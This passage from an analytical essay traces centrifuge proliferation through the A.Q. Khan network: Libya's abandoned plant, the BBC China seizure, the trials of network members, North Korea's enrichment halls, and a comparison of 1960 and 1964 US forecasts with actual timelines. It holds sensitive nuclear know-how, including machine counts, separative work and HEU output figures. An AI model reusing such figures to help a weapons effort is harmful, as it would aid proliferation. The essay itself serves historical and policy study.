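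Albright and Hinderstein estimated that if the network had kept helping, Libya could have assembled the plant in about four or five years and then made significant amounts of highly enriched uranium. The network offered continuing technical assistance, which might have made up for some of Libya's lack of experience. But the estimate depends on somebody making rotors for 10,000 P-2s, and nobody in the network had yet shown that they could make them in quantity. Iran, with more engineers and an earlier start, took about eight years of serious work to build a plant of P-1s, which are easier to make. Four or five years therefore looks too short, although Libya gave up for political reasons before the estimate could be tested.

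### How the network came apart

Albright and Hinderstein write that American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000. The Tinners were among the Americans' sources, but accounts differ on when they began to help. Press reports said that Urs had worked for the CIA since 2000 or 2001. In court in 2012, his father testified that he himself had made the first contact, and that the family had signed a one-million-dollar contract with a CIA front company on 18 June 2003. Urs did not contradict him.

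The date matters because the three men admitted helping Libya until June 2003. If the press reports are right, Urs was already working for the CIA when he set up production at SCOPE. If his father was right, SCOPE's last shipment still left Malaysia about two months after the family signed the contract. Either way, the CIA was probably watching a plant being supplied, and it must have decided at some point that it had learned enough.

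On 4 October 2003 the authorities searched the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, in the Italian port of Taranto. Its owner had cooperated after learning of the intelligence about its cargo, according to Deutsche Welle's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. The authorities removed five containers holding wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The Malaysian police's inventory lists about 25,000 aluminium parts of nine kinds. These included casings for 2,208 centrifuges but only 1,056 stationary tubes, which may be why some accounts describe the cargo as parts for 1,000 machines.

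The BBC China was also carrying Turkish-made parts, which went on to Libya, and Tahir said he sent another Turkish consignment through Dubai two weeks later. A container of P-2 components from the ship reached Libya as late as March 2004, and Libya reported it to the IAEA. Incomplete intelligence seems the likelier reason that the Turkish goods got through when the Malaysian ones did not, though the Malaysian police found the difference suspicious.

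Libya's secret talks with the United States and Britain began in March 2003, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya's Nuclear Update* (2004). That was seven months before the search at Taranto, so the seizure did not prompt the talks. But it probably made it harder for Libya to hold anything back, and the public announcement came eleven weeks after the seizure.

In November, officers from the CIA and Britain's MI6 asked the Malaysian police for help. Other investigations followed once Libya had begun to talk. Albright and Hinderstein think officials publicised the seizure too early, which warned members of the network and gave some of them time to destroy evidence.

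### Khan's confession and what Islamabad knew

The Pakistani government was reluctant to arrest Khan, whom most Pakistanis regarded as a national hero. Colin Powell, then the US secretary of state, later recalled telling President Pervez Musharraf early in 2004 that Washington would make its information public within a few weeks. Khan was soon in custody. In February he confessed to selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea and said that he alone was responsible. Musharraf's government gave him a conditional pardon and kept him under house arrest. It let the IAEA send him written questions but did not let any foreigner interview him.

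Khan later withdrew his claim to sole responsibility and said he had only followed government orders. Both versions suited him when he gave them, since the confession came with a pardon and the retraction might have restored his reputation. Albright and Rietz give the retraction little credibility. They think he sold to Libya and Iran without government authority, and that his dealings with North Korea went beyond what the government had approved.

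Albright had been less definite in 2005, when he and Hinderstein wrote that many experts doubted Khan had acted independently. They blamed successive Pakistani governments for denying any involvement and obstructing investigations. The two positions are compatible, because a government can protect Khan from inquiries without having ordered what he did.

Some of Libya's equipment certainly came from Pakistan's own programme. At least one of the P-1 casings had been in use there until 1987, and officials in the supplier country confirmed that the two sample P-2s had come from it. Tahir said Khan had told him that aircraft carried uranium hexafluoride and centrifuges directly from Pakistan to Libya in 2001 and 2002. If so, people outside Khan's laboratory probably had to let the cargo through. But this is second-hand testimony from a suspect, and even if accurate, it does not show how senior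 those people were. Khan had long run his laboratory with little supervision. Most likely, some officials knew enough to be suspicious and chose not to ask. Pakistan detained many of Khan's associates but prosecuted none, so no court has tested this.

### The trials

| Person | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Tahir | About four years' detention in Malaysia, without charge |
| Friedrich Tinner | Two-year suspended sentence in Switzerland |
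| Urs Tinner | 50 months, already served before the trial |
| Marco Tinner | 41 months, already served before the trial |
| Lerch | Five and a half years in Germany, of which he served two |
| Wisser | Three years' correctional supervision and an 18-year suspended sentence in South Africa |
| Geiges | 13-year suspended sentence in South Africa |

Few of the others went to trial. Albright and Rietz list Peter Griffin among those who were never prosecuted. Griffin, a British businessman, drew up the plans for Libya's workshop, according to Tahir.

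The South African case produced the most useful admissions. Wisser dropped the story about water purification after prosecutors showed him conclusive evidence against it, and in September 2007 he pleaded guilty to seven charges, three concerning Libya and four concerning Pakistan (South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction, 2007). In his plea he named Khan, Tahir and Lerch as the people he had worked with, according to a cable from the US Embassy in Pretoria, *AQ Khan Trial* (2007).

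The plea also made a public trial unnecessary. Mail & Guardian's *Progress in Wisser nuke trial* (2007) reports that the trial could have lasted up to three years and would have included highly sensitive evidence about the network. Wisser instead had to tell the authorities what he knew. According to BASIC's *Singing about Dr Khan in South Africa*, South African officials complained that he had so far withheld this information, and one said he would go to prison for about ten years if he did not cooperate. Geiges, who was seriously ill with cancer, reached a similar agreement in February 2008.

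Geiges had spoken more freely to the journalist Steve Coll, whose interviews Perkovich (2006) discusses in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*. He said that he was three years from retirement and did not want to lose his job. About two years into the work he realised that the customer must be in the Middle East, but reassured himself that the plant could make only about 24 kilograms of material a year, enough for one bomb. At that rate, he said, it would take two hundred years to catch up with Israel. (The output he assumed, five grams an hour, comes to almost 44 kilograms a year.) Griffin told Coll that the world would be safer if everybody had a big stick. Perkovich thinks that greed was the main motive, but that the unfairness of letting only some countries have nuclear weapons made the greed easier to excuse. From his account, Geiges seems to have been motivated more by fear of losing his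 pension.

The Swiss case against the Tinners nearly collapsed. Deutsche Welle (2012) reported that the United States pressed Switzerland not to prosecute them and to destroy sensitive evidence. In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of the seized material, which Albright and Rietz put at some 900,000 computer files on more than 80 drives. Prosecutors rebuilt their case from copies that officials had overlooked, and in 2012 the court accepted a plea bargain because it feared that a full trial would fail.

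As a result, the judges heard no evidence on the main charges. They could question the Tinners about money, but the three said they knew little about the accounts or could not remember. The court never ruled on their work for foreign intelligence services because the government had refused to authorise a prosecution for it, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011). The plea agreement counted their help to the CIA in their favour, but according to Albright and Rietz, the judges thought the family had cooperated mainly for money and out of fear of the consequences, at a time when Tahir was not paying its bills.

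These cases are reliable evidence of who made which goods, because prosecutors could check the defendants' statements against the equipment and shipping and payment records. They are less useful for finding other customers. Prosecutors charged people for deals they could prove, and a defendant who wanted a light sentence had no reason to mention other deals. UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog report chief hails Libyan cooperation* (2004) reported that in February 2004 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, was still trying to find out whether other countries had received the technology or the weapon design. A year later Albright and Hinderstein thought that some workshops might have made parts that went to an unknown buyer.

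### The digital copies

Designs are even harder to trace than parts. Libya said it had received its weapon documents only on paper, and it handed them over. The IAEA said it was practically impossible to establish whether there had been others. Investigators then found that members of the network had a good deal of information on building nuclear weapons, some of it on computers. The information included documents on casting and machining highly enriched uranium and on testing weapon components, which were more up to date than the 15-page document found in Iran.

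In its final report on Libya in 2008, the IAEA warned that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. Albright and Hinderstein had already called the network's library of designs and manuals the key to its success, and feared that the library could become the core of another network.

The Swiss kept the surviving copies of the Tinner files until the judgments were final. Swissinfo reported that they then destroyed the files under IAEA supervision, except for a few documents on uranium enrichment that the agency had asked for. But other governments had received copies of some of the evidence during the investigation, and Albright and Rietz wrote in 2012 that the Tinners were suspected of still having centrifuge and weapon designs. The United States has Libya's centrifuges in storage, but nobody knows how many copies of the drawings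 exist.

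## North Korea: evidence from visitors, intelligence and satellite images

Inspectors counted Libya's centrifuges and for many years could count Iran's, but they have never seen an enrichment plant in North Korea, which expelled them in April 2009. The public evidence comes from one short visit by American academics, photographs that the North Korean government chose to publish, satellite images and traces of foreign purchases. We depend largely on Khan and President Musharraf for what Pakistan sent and when, and each had reasons to blame the other.

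### Missiles and centrifuges

North Korea's dealings with Khan's laboratory probably began with missiles. According to *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (Heinonen, 2020), their relations grew in 1993, when Pakistan's prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, visited North Korea to acquire missile technology. Heinonen, a former chief inspector at the IAEA, writes that the agency had information that the missile agreement between Pakistan and North Korea also covered nuclear cooperation. The *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011), by the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, suggests that Khan may have traded a starter kit of centrifuges and parts, along with training, for missile technology.

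Khan said that North Korean technicians had access to his laboratory as early as 1993 or 1994 and learned about centrifuges there. Albright and Hinderstein add that Khan travelled to North Korea, and that North Koreans visited the laboratory until at least 2001. Pakistan said these visits were about conventional weapons and denied any official nuclear cooperation.

Musharraf's figure for the number of centrifuges grew. In September 2005 he told The New York Times that Khan had sent "probably a dozen", according to Space War's *Musharraf Khan Supplied Probably A Dozen Centrifuges To Pyongyang* (2005), although VOA reported the same interview as "more than a dozen". Heinonen, citing Musharraf's 2006 memoir, gives two dozen, some P-1s and some P-2s. The difference hardly matters for making bomb material, because even 24 machines at 5 SWU a year each would need about forty years to do the enrichment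 work for one weapon, but the machines were useful as models to copy.

The delivery date matters more and is also disputed. Heinonen puts the transfer after 1997 but notes later reports that it took place in 2000 or 2002. Khan dated it to 2000, claiming that Pakistani security officials had supervised the loading of a North Korean plane that year (Ahmad 2008, *Qadeer links Musharraf to nuke delivery*). This claim contradicted his 2004 confession. Musharraf was in power in 2000 but not in 1997, so neither he nor Khan is a neutral witness on the date.

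North Korea's own account also changed. According to the UN panel, North Korea reportedly told Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, in 1992 that it had considered enrichment but found it too difficult technically. In 2004 an official at Yongbyon, the main nuclear complex, reportedly said that the country had run a centrifuge programme in the 1980s but had given it up in favour of plutonium. Both statements may have been true of the years before Khan's help arrived. But until 2009 the government officially denied having any enrichment programme.

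### The purchases and the accusation of 2002

North Korea's foreign purchases provide a partial check on these accounts. 38 North's *North Korea’s Nuclear Enrichment* (2011), also by Heinonen, reports that North Korea bought vacuum equipment from a German company in the late 1980s, mostly for a plant that made reactor fuel. But it tried to buy more in 2002, when that plant was already complete, which points to enrichment. It had also tried to buy a large amount of maraging steel in 1997.

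North Korea then sought aluminium tubes, presumably for casings, since the P-2's rotor is steel. The UN panel reports that a Russian company supplied enough tubes for 2,700 P-2s, and that a German tried to export British-made tubing for another 4,000 early in 2003. Heinonen's 2011 article counts the British aluminium as delivered, while the panel describes only an attempt. In either case, North Korea was trying to equip a plant with thousands of centrifuges.

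The best physical evidence came from Libya. The IAEA (2011) traced three cylinders of uranium hexafluoride that Khan's network had delivered there in 2000 and 2001, and found that all three had passed through North Korea. It thought the natural uranium in the large cylinder very likely came from North Korea. If so, North Korea must have had an undeclared plant for making uranium hexafluoride before 2001, and was supplying Khan's network as well as buying from it.

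On 16 October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged an enrichment programme to an American delegation. North Korea denied the admission and did not answer the IAEA's request for an explanation. North Korea's purchases suggest that the American accusation was broadly right, but pressing it ended the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium production in return for two power reactors. North Korea then announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, extracted plutonium from 8,000 stored fuel rods and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

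### Hecker's visit

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, made his fourth visit to Yongbyon on 12 November 2010 with two Stanford colleagues, John Lewis and Robert Carlin. *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes a hurried visit of three and a half hours. The chief process engineer told the visitors that he had not wanted to show them the plant, but his superiors had ordered him to.

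They entered a building about 100 metres long, climbed to an observation area on the second floor and looked down through windows into two halls. Hecker, who had expected a few small cascades at most, saw more than a thousand centrifuges in neat lines, with three lines of pairs running the length of each hall. The casings looked like smooth aluminium, about 20 centimetres across and 1.8 metres high, with three thin steel tubes coming out of the top of each. The control room, with its flat screens and digital displays, would have fitted into a modern American plant, while the older control rooms at Yongbyon looked like something from the 1950s.

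The rest of what Hecker learned came from questioning the engineer, who said that:

- the plant held 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades;
- the machines were not P-1s, and their rotors were made of alloys containing iron;
- the plant's capacity was 8,000 SWU a year;
- it was enriching uranium to an average of 3.5 percent, as fuel for a small reactor under construction nearby;
- North Korea had made all the components itself;
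- work had begun in April 2009 and finished a few days before the visit.

The figures are consistent with each other. They imply 4 SWU per machine, slightly less than one would expect of a P-2. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report*, note that Khan's network circulated a P-2 cascade design with 344 machines, and that 2,000 machines divided into six cascades would give about 333 in each. The IAEA interviewed Hecker and found the layout and the size of the machines broadly consistent with the network's design. One expert who spoke to the UN panel was less sure, because the diameter and cascade size did not quite match what he expected of P-2s.

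Hecker could not confirm that the plant was running. His hosts said emphatically that it was, and nothing he saw contradicted them, but he thought that cascades of this size normally take much longer to bring into operation. He could not count the machines either. "The North Koreans say it was 2,000. It was a lot," Carlin said (Hendren, 2010, *North Korea Reveals Stunning Nuclear Advance*). From the window the visitors could see only casings, which would have looked much the same if they were empty. Hecker got no concrete answers when he asked about bearings and the machines for shaping rotors. When he asked whether the plant could make bomb material, a senior official replied that anyone could tell from the control room monitors that it was set up for reactor fuel, but the guides had rushed Hecker past the monitors too quickly for him to read them.

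If the plant could do what the engineer claimed, then with some repiping it could also have made up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two weapons.

### Where the machines came from

The hall had housed a workshop for making fuel rods, and outside monitors worked in the building until April 2009. North Korea must therefore have installed all 2,000 machines in the nineteen months before Hecker's visit. The UN panel thought it unrealistic that the country had also developed the centrifuges in that time. The panel strongly believed that engineers had built and tested them at a secret site, then moved them to Yongbyon or built copies there.

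Most experts had not expected a plant on this scale. In the summer of 2010 Hecker and two co-authors had written that North Korea was not technically ready to enrich uranium beyond laboratory scale. They had judged the programme by the purchases they knew about, and North Korea had evidently made others. In 2020 Heinonen still knew of no evidence that it had obtained maraging steel for the rotors. North Korea may have bought the steel secretly, made it domestically or used a weaker material.

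Albright and Brannan (2011), in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, concluded that if the engineer told the truth, North Korea had done better than Iran, with a more advanced centrifuge and in less time. Training may explain part of this, because North Koreans, unlike the Libyans and Iranians, apparently worked alongside people who already ran centrifuges. North Korea's nuclear establishment had also built a reactor and a plutonium plant in the 1980s with no known foreign help. It is hard to tell how much each advantage contributed.

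### The other halls

Hecker's main worry was that an equal or larger plant, set up for bomb material, existed somewhere else. Analysts had one candidate, Kangson, near Pyongyang, but disagreed about it. In December 2020 Heinonen argued that new evidence suggested Kangson was not an enrichment plant. Photographs have since shown Kim Jong Un in an enrichment hall that Arms Control Wonk's *A new enrichment plant at Yongbyon* identifies as Kangson. The IAEA now describes the site as an operating enrichment plant. According to The Star's *New nuclear facilities emerge* (2026), the agency sees signs that an annex built there in 2024 began operating in January 2026.

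Analysts spotted the next plant much sooner. Satellite images reviewed by CSIS, a Washington research institute, show that construction of another building at Yongbyon began in mid-December 2024 and that the outside was largely complete by early June 2025. That month the IAEA said the building resembled the one at Kangson. Euronews (2026) reported that in April 2026 Grossi expected a significant increase in capacity but said it was "not easy to calculate" without a visit.

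Kim visited an enrichment hall on 3 June 2026, and state media published photographs. Five days later, Grossi said the interior was consistent with the new building, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. The photographs show cascades on two floors, and the IAEA thinks there is room for up to 28. One expert cited in 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) estimates that 28 cascades would hold about 4,600 centrifuges, and another estimates an output of 100 to 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If that is a yearly figure, 100 kilograms implies about 4 SWU per machine, the performance Hecker's hosts claimed in 2010. An output of 200 kilograms implies more than 8, and so a better centrifuge, but photographs of the casings can't show which figure is right.

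North Korea's total enrichment capacity is just as uncertain. VERTIC, a London group that studies treaty verification, estimates it at 90,900 SWU a year including the new plant, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is more than eleven times the capacity claimed in 2010. VERTIC thinks it would yield about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for fifteen weapons at 25 kilograms each.

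Grossi told the IAEA's board on 18 November 2026 that North Korea had begun another extension to the original Yongbyon plant in mid-September and finished the outside by late October (The Korea Times, *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026). Zwirko's *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (2026) reports that independent analysts had described the work in September. The Korea Times lists Kusong as a third suspected enrichment site, though Grossi's September statement named only Yongbyon and Kangson.

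### The shortest and longest plausible lag

| Milestone | Earliest plausible date | Latest plausible date |
|---|---|---|
| Design in hand | 1993, if the first trainees brought designs home | 2002, the latest reported delivery |
| First working machine | Late 1990s | September 2009, when North Korea announced successful experiments |
| First working cascade | About 1999 | End of 2010, if Hecker's hosts were roughly truthful |
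| Production plant | 2005 | End of 2010, on the same condition |
| Enough HEU for one weapon | About 2006 | 2016, when North Korea reportedly said it was making HEU |

The earliest dates rely on a rule of thumb that Heinonen takes from experienced centrifuge developers. The developers allow one year to test single machines, a second for small cascades, a third for full-size cascades, and two more to build up a plant of 1,000 to 2,000 centrifuges. Heinonen concludes that North Korea could have had such a plant in 2005 at the earliest.

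The longest plausible lag is about seventeen years for both the first cascade and the production plant, from training in 1993 to the hall Hecker saw in 2010. The shortest, by the rule of thumb, is about two years to a small cascade and five to a production plant. Subtracting the latest start from the earliest finish can't give a minimum here, because it would have the first cascade running three years before the machines arrived. A lag of about ten years for the plant seems most likely, with delivery in the late 1990s and a working plant at a secret site a few years before 2010, but the evidence would also fit seven or thirteen years.

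### How secrecy distorts the estimate

Outsiders usually notice a secret programme some time after it starts, and notice its success some time after it succeeds. The lag they measure is therefore

measured lag = true lag + delay in noticing the success − delay in noticing the start

Suppose North Korea had the designs in 1997 and a working plant in 2007, a true lag of ten years. An analyst who counted from the American accusation in 2002 to Hecker's visit in 2010 would measure eight years. An analyst who believed the engineer would measure nineteen months. Similarly, if inspectors had accepted Iran's false start date of 1997, they would have measured its lag as ten years instead of twenty.

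North Korea's production plant came roughly 22 to 30 years after Pakistan's plant of the early 1980s. Measuring from plant to plant avoids having to date the hidden start of North Korea's program, and secrecy about its plant can only make the lag look too long. But the lag includes the years before anyone had offered North Korea a centrifuge, so it is a poor guide to how fast a determined buyer can build a plant.

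Analysts also fill gaps in the record with what they know of other countries. The UN panel reasoned that an industrial-scale pilot plant usually takes 10 to 20 years, and so placed the start of North Korea's programme in the 1990s. This is a sensible way to estimate a missing date, but citing North Korea as another programme that took 10 to 20 years would then partly count the other countries twice.

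The record leaves out programmes that nobody has found, so it understates how widely the technology has spread if some of them worked, and overstates how easy it is to master if some of them failed and closed. The known cases cannot show which omission is larger, and the chance of discovery differs from site to site. Analysts spotted the new building at Yongbyon in satellite images within months because they were already watching the complex and knew what an enrichment plant there might look like. But they had also been watching it in 2009 and 2010, when North Korea installed 2,000 centrifuges in an existing building, and nobody outside knew until Hecker saw them through the window.

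## How long the spread took, compared with forecasts made in the 1960s

The table puts the four programmes side by side. Where the evidence conflicts, it gives the earliest and latest plausible dates.

| Milestone | Pakistan | Iran | Libya | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design in hand | December 1975 | 1987 | January 1991 | 1993 to 2002 |
| First working machine | By April 1978 | 1999 | By October 2000, but tested without uranium | Late 1990s to 2009 |
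| First working cascade | 1978 to early 1980s | 2003 for 10 machines, 2006 for 164 | Not reached | About 1999 to 2010 |
| Production plant | Early 1980s | 2007 | Not reached | 2005 to 2010 |
| Enough HEU for one weapon | About 1985 | 2022, at 60 percent | Not reached | About 2006 to 2016 |

### What took three decades and what did not

The spread took about three decades. Khan left the Netherlands in December 1975, and North Korea, the last of the four to get the designs, had a production plant 29 to 35 years later. Much of that time was spent waiting for the designs. Iran got its first drawings about eleven years after the theft, Libya about fifteen and North Korea at least seventeen. The wait depended on when Khan was ready to sell and when a government was ready to buy, so it is weak evidence of how hard centrifuges are to build. Libya could have had the technology years earlier if it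 had accepted Khan's offer in 1984.

The figures are quite different when measured from the day each country had a design. In the next table, "early 1980s" means 1980 to 1983, and Libya's count stops in December 2003, when it gave up its programme. North Korea's lower figures use the centrifuge developers' rule of thumb, plus a year for making the HEU.

| Years from design in hand to | Pakistan | Iran | Libya | North Korea |
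|---|---|---|---|---|
| First working cascade | 2 to 7 | 16 for 10 machines, 19 for 164 | Not in 13 | 2 to 17 |
| Production plant | 4 to 7 | 20 | Not in 13 | 5 to 17 |
| Enough HEU for one weapon | 9 or 10 | 35 | Not in 13 | 6 to 23 |

No country took three decades to get a cascade or a plant working. Only Iran took that long to produce a weapon's worth of HEU. It took 35 years, and its plant was running for the last fifteen of them. If Iran had used the plant to make weapons material from the start in 2007, it would have had enough by about 2010 or 2011, 23 or 24 years after it got the drawings.

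The times are shorter still when counted from the first working machine. From that point, Pakistan took two to five years to reach a production plant, and Iran took eight, including its two-year suspension. This measure is closest to what American analysts tried to forecast in 1960, because they assumed that a country would begin by buying a working centrifuge.

### The 1960 forecast

In two letters, on 15 and 19 February 1960, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its contractor Union Carbide how quickly a country without nuclear weapons could make one with centrifuges. Union Carbide's report, *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons* (Levin, Hatch and Von Halle, 1960), is dated 26 February. It divided countries into three classes. Class X had advanced industry, like West Germany and Sweden. Class Y had technical competence but limited industry, like Brazil and Israel. Class Z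 had little of either, like Egypt and Cuba. The report estimated that Classes X, Y and Z would need about 5, 6.5 and 8 years to produce a first weapon, compared with 4 for the United States.

The method was simple. The analysts worked out what the job would take in America, then scaled it by each country's consumption of steel and electricity. They first calculated a country's industrial size, S, as

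S = √[(steel ÷ US steel) × (electricity ÷ US electricity)]

and then its industrial level, L, in the same way but with consumption per head. The country's overall industrial capability was √(S × L). A country that used 4 percent as much steel and electricity as the United States in total, and 25 percent as much per head, would score √(0.04 × 0.25) = 0.1. To turn the scores into conversion factors for time, cost and manpower, the analysts compared them with the past industrial experience of countries for which they had data.

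The analysts thought American engineers could build the centrifuge plant in three years. They allowed 3.9 years in a class X country, 5.4 in class Y and 7.2 in class Z, which means they multiplied the American time by 1.3, 1.8 and 2.4. They then added a year in each case, evidently for the plant to produce its first 50 kilograms of HEU.

The covering letter warned that "we claim no special qualifications" for translating American requirements into foreign ones, and that there had been no time for a thorough study. Steel and electricity are also rather blunt measures, because they show whether a country has heavy industry but not whether it has a few dozen good engineers and a government that will support them for ten years.

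The forecast was also optimistic because it assumed that countries would buy a working centrifuge. Class X and Y countries would copy the machine, while class Z countries would probably buy all their centrifuges and hire foreign advisers. Most of the development time would therefore go on connecting the machines and controlling the flow of gas between them. As far as the analysts knew, nobody had yet done this with even two centrifuges.

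### Fifteen people in fifteen months

The Commission soon had better evidence. Its staff had considered a centrifuge programme costing $2 million a year, but the production division preferred a smaller one, mainly to learn how a group of centrifuges behaved as a cascade. The division thought nobody could properly judge the risk of more countries making bombs without knowing this. The Commission seems to have approved something close to the smaller programme, and Union Carbide began work later in 1960.

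The team never had more than 15 people. Within 15 months it had learned to make all the components itself and had built and run a cascade at 80 percent efficiency, according to a history quoted in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

The team had advantages that few countries could match. It started from the machine Zippe had just rebuilt in Virginia, and it worked for the company that ran the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, where uranium hexafluoride was an everyday material. Its rotor was simple to make, a single short tube without bellows, and it did not have to build a plant. But the result still shows that getting a cascade running need not take a decade or a large engineering staff.

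American centrifuge work in the Second World War shows more clearly how much a good starting design matters. Wellerstein notes that in 1941 the American bomb project gave centrifuges nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion and left all the centrifuge work to Beams's laboratory. The effort failed, largely because Beams never found the right bearing and suspension. Using Zippe's solution, a team small enough to fit in a classroom later succeeded in just over a year.

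Zippe's machine worked in a cascade but was not good enough for a plant. Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964) reported in *Nth Power Evaluation* that Oak Ridge had run a number of these machines for a considerable time, but that they lost too much gas and their performance varied. Making 50 kilograms of HEU a year would have taken 19,800 of them, close to the 21,000 that Zippe's own output figure implies. Even in an advanced industrial country, the whole facility would have cost about $107 million. The analysts included Zippe's machine only for comparison and based their main estimates on a newer, larger one.

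### The 1964 revision

Government censors blacked out the table of times in the released copy of the 1964 study, but the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) repeated the main results in a summary for the White House.

| Years to a first weapon's worth of HEU | Class X | Class Y | Class Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 forecast | 5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 1964 forecast, knowing American work | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 1964 forecast, without that knowledge | 8 | 12 | Probably could not do it |

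The National Security Archive gives 9 years for a class Y country without American knowledge. This looks like a mistake, because the Commission's summary gives 12, and in the 1964 study a country without that knowledge takes four or five years longer than one with it.

The revision hardly changed the estimates for countries with access to the centrifuge design. It added a separate estimate for countries without the design, because by 1964 the European governments had classified their research and a country could no longer count on buying a working machine or reading how to make one. At first sight, this addition makes the centrifuge look harder than the analysts had thought in 1960, even though a small team had mastered it in the meantime.

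The figures also suggest how long the analysts expected learning to take. For the newer machine, Levin and colleagues allowed 2.6 years of construction in class X, 3.6 in class Y and 4.8 in class Z. If making the first 50 kilograms again took a year, a country that already had the drawings would have roughly 1.4, 2.4 or 3.2 years to learn how to make the machines and run them together. The class X figure is close to the 15 months the American team had taken.

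The 1964 forecast also estimated that knowing the American design would save a class X country three years and a class Y country five. The estimate of how much time Khan's theft saved Pakistan is similar, with two or three years most likely and five possible. The analysts thought a class Z country would get a centrifuge with the design but never without it. They were probably too pessimistic about class Z, since Pakistan's own physicists did a good deal of the development.

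### Forecast and outcome

The relevant forecasts for the four programmes are those for countries with access to a design. The Commission used "knowledge" to mean blueprints and similar material, the kind of material Khan took and later sold, although his was flawed. The 1965 summary lists Pakistan as an example of class Z and India as an example of class Y. The other three countries do not appear in it, so their classes below are a guess.

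| Country | Forecast in years | Actual years from design to enough HEU |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan (class Z) | 9 | 9 or 10 |
| Iran (class Y or Z) | 7 to 9 | 35 |
| Libya (probably class Z) | 9 | Not reached in 13 |
| North Korea (class Y or Z) | 7 to 9 | 6 to 23 |

The forecasts were based on 50 kilograms of HEU per weapon, but 25 kilograms is enough for the kind of weapon assumed in most of the recent estimates. Using the lower amount would shorten each forecast by perhaps half a year.

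The forecast for Pakistan was almost exactly right, though partly by luck. The analysts expected a class Z country to buy finished centrifuges and bring in foreign experts. Pakistan instead bought parts and materials, built the machines itself and relied on its own scientists, several of whom had trained in Europe. Khan did much of what the analysts had expected a foreign adviser to do. The programme also had steady political support and a director who could spend freely, so non-technical problems caused little delay. Of the four cases, Pakistan's is therefore the most likely to show how technically difficult the job was.

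Iran missed the forecast by more than 25 years, mostly for reasons that had little to do with engineering. The programme was small for about ten of those years, and the suspension took up a little over two. For another fifteen, the plant was running but Iran chose not to make weapons material. The 1964 study was never meant to describe an effort as small as Iran's early one. It assumed that building a plant in a class Y country would take 1,040 people at the peak of construction, 80 of them technical staff, while Iran says it had three researchers for the first six years.

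That leaves about eight years of serious work on the plant, plus the two to three and a half years it would have needed to make the HEU. The total of ten to twelve years is only a few years longer than the forecast. Technical difficulty and poor management probably both contributed to the extra time, and their effects are hard to separate. A rotor crash caused by bad bellows is a technical failure, but it is also a management failure because someone accepted the bellows. If Iran's account is true, its six-year delay with the P-2 drawings likewise resulted as much from a staffing decision as from a problem with the machine.

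Libya is the hardest case to score. The UN embargo interrupted its first attempt, and it started again only in July 1995. Counting from then, it gave up after about eight and a half years, before the nine-year forecast had run out, but it was nowhere near meeting that forecast. It had also worked in a strange sequence, ordering thousands of P-2s around the time it first got a single P-1 to run.

Libya followed the route the analysts described for a class Z country more closely than Pakistan did. It tried to buy ready-made centrifuges from abroad, along with almost all the supporting equipment and technical help. The analysts had assumed that foreign vendors could supply working machines, but Khan's suppliers could not make the P-2's rotors, and Libya had too little experience to make them itself. Money and a willing seller were not enough to overcome the technical difficulty.

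North Korea's dates are too uncertain to test the forecast. If the plant took about ten years, as seems most likely, and the first weapon's worth of HEU took another year, the forecast was two to four years too short. A plausible reason is that enrichment was a low priority for North Korea. In 1964 Levin and colleagues thought that a class Y country wanting a few secret weapons would find plutonium the surer route, because information about it was openly available. North Korea already had a reactor and a plutonium plant when Khan's machines arrived, and it used plutonium for its first bomb.

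Industrial strength did not predict how the four countries would rank by time taken. Pakistan, which the Commission had placed in the weakest class, has the shortest well-documented time. The forecasts also did not predict which countries would try. The Commission's examples of class X were West Germany, Sweden, Japan, the Netherlands and Italy, and none of them has built a nuclear weapon. The analysts were estimating how long the work would take a determined government, and seven to nine years was a reasonable, slightly optimistic estimate. This comparison does not show whether export controls lengthened the work.

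Kemp thinks nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge without help, which is a stronger claim than the analysts of 1964 made. He draws on the histories of twenty countries and on once-secret American and British studies. Libya's failure is consistent with his view, because Libya was trying to buy a much more difficult machine. If it had put fifteen good engineers to work on a short, single-tube rotor in 1995, it might have had a small cascade by 2000. But a machine like Zippe's does so little separative work that, on Oak Ridge's figures, Libya would have needed about 9,900 of them to make 25 kilograms of HEU a year, almost as many as the P-2s it ordered.

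## Did export controls slow the spread? Evidence from comparing countries

The American analysts of 1964 thought that withholding their centrifuge design would slow most countries by years and probably stop the weakest. Export controls, the laws that require a licence to sell listed goods or know-how abroad, rest on much the same belief. Comparing countries' histories gives a rough test of it. If foreign help matters that much, countries without it should have taken longer than countries that got it, or failed.

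### Kemp's twenty countries

Kemp has made the largest comparison of this kind. Besides reading histories and government studies, he interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, Pakistan and Iran among them, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He set out the numbers in a chapter for Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), a book from the US Army War College. It lists twenty countries that developed or acquired centrifuges. (The interview mentions 21 programmes, so one country may have had two.)

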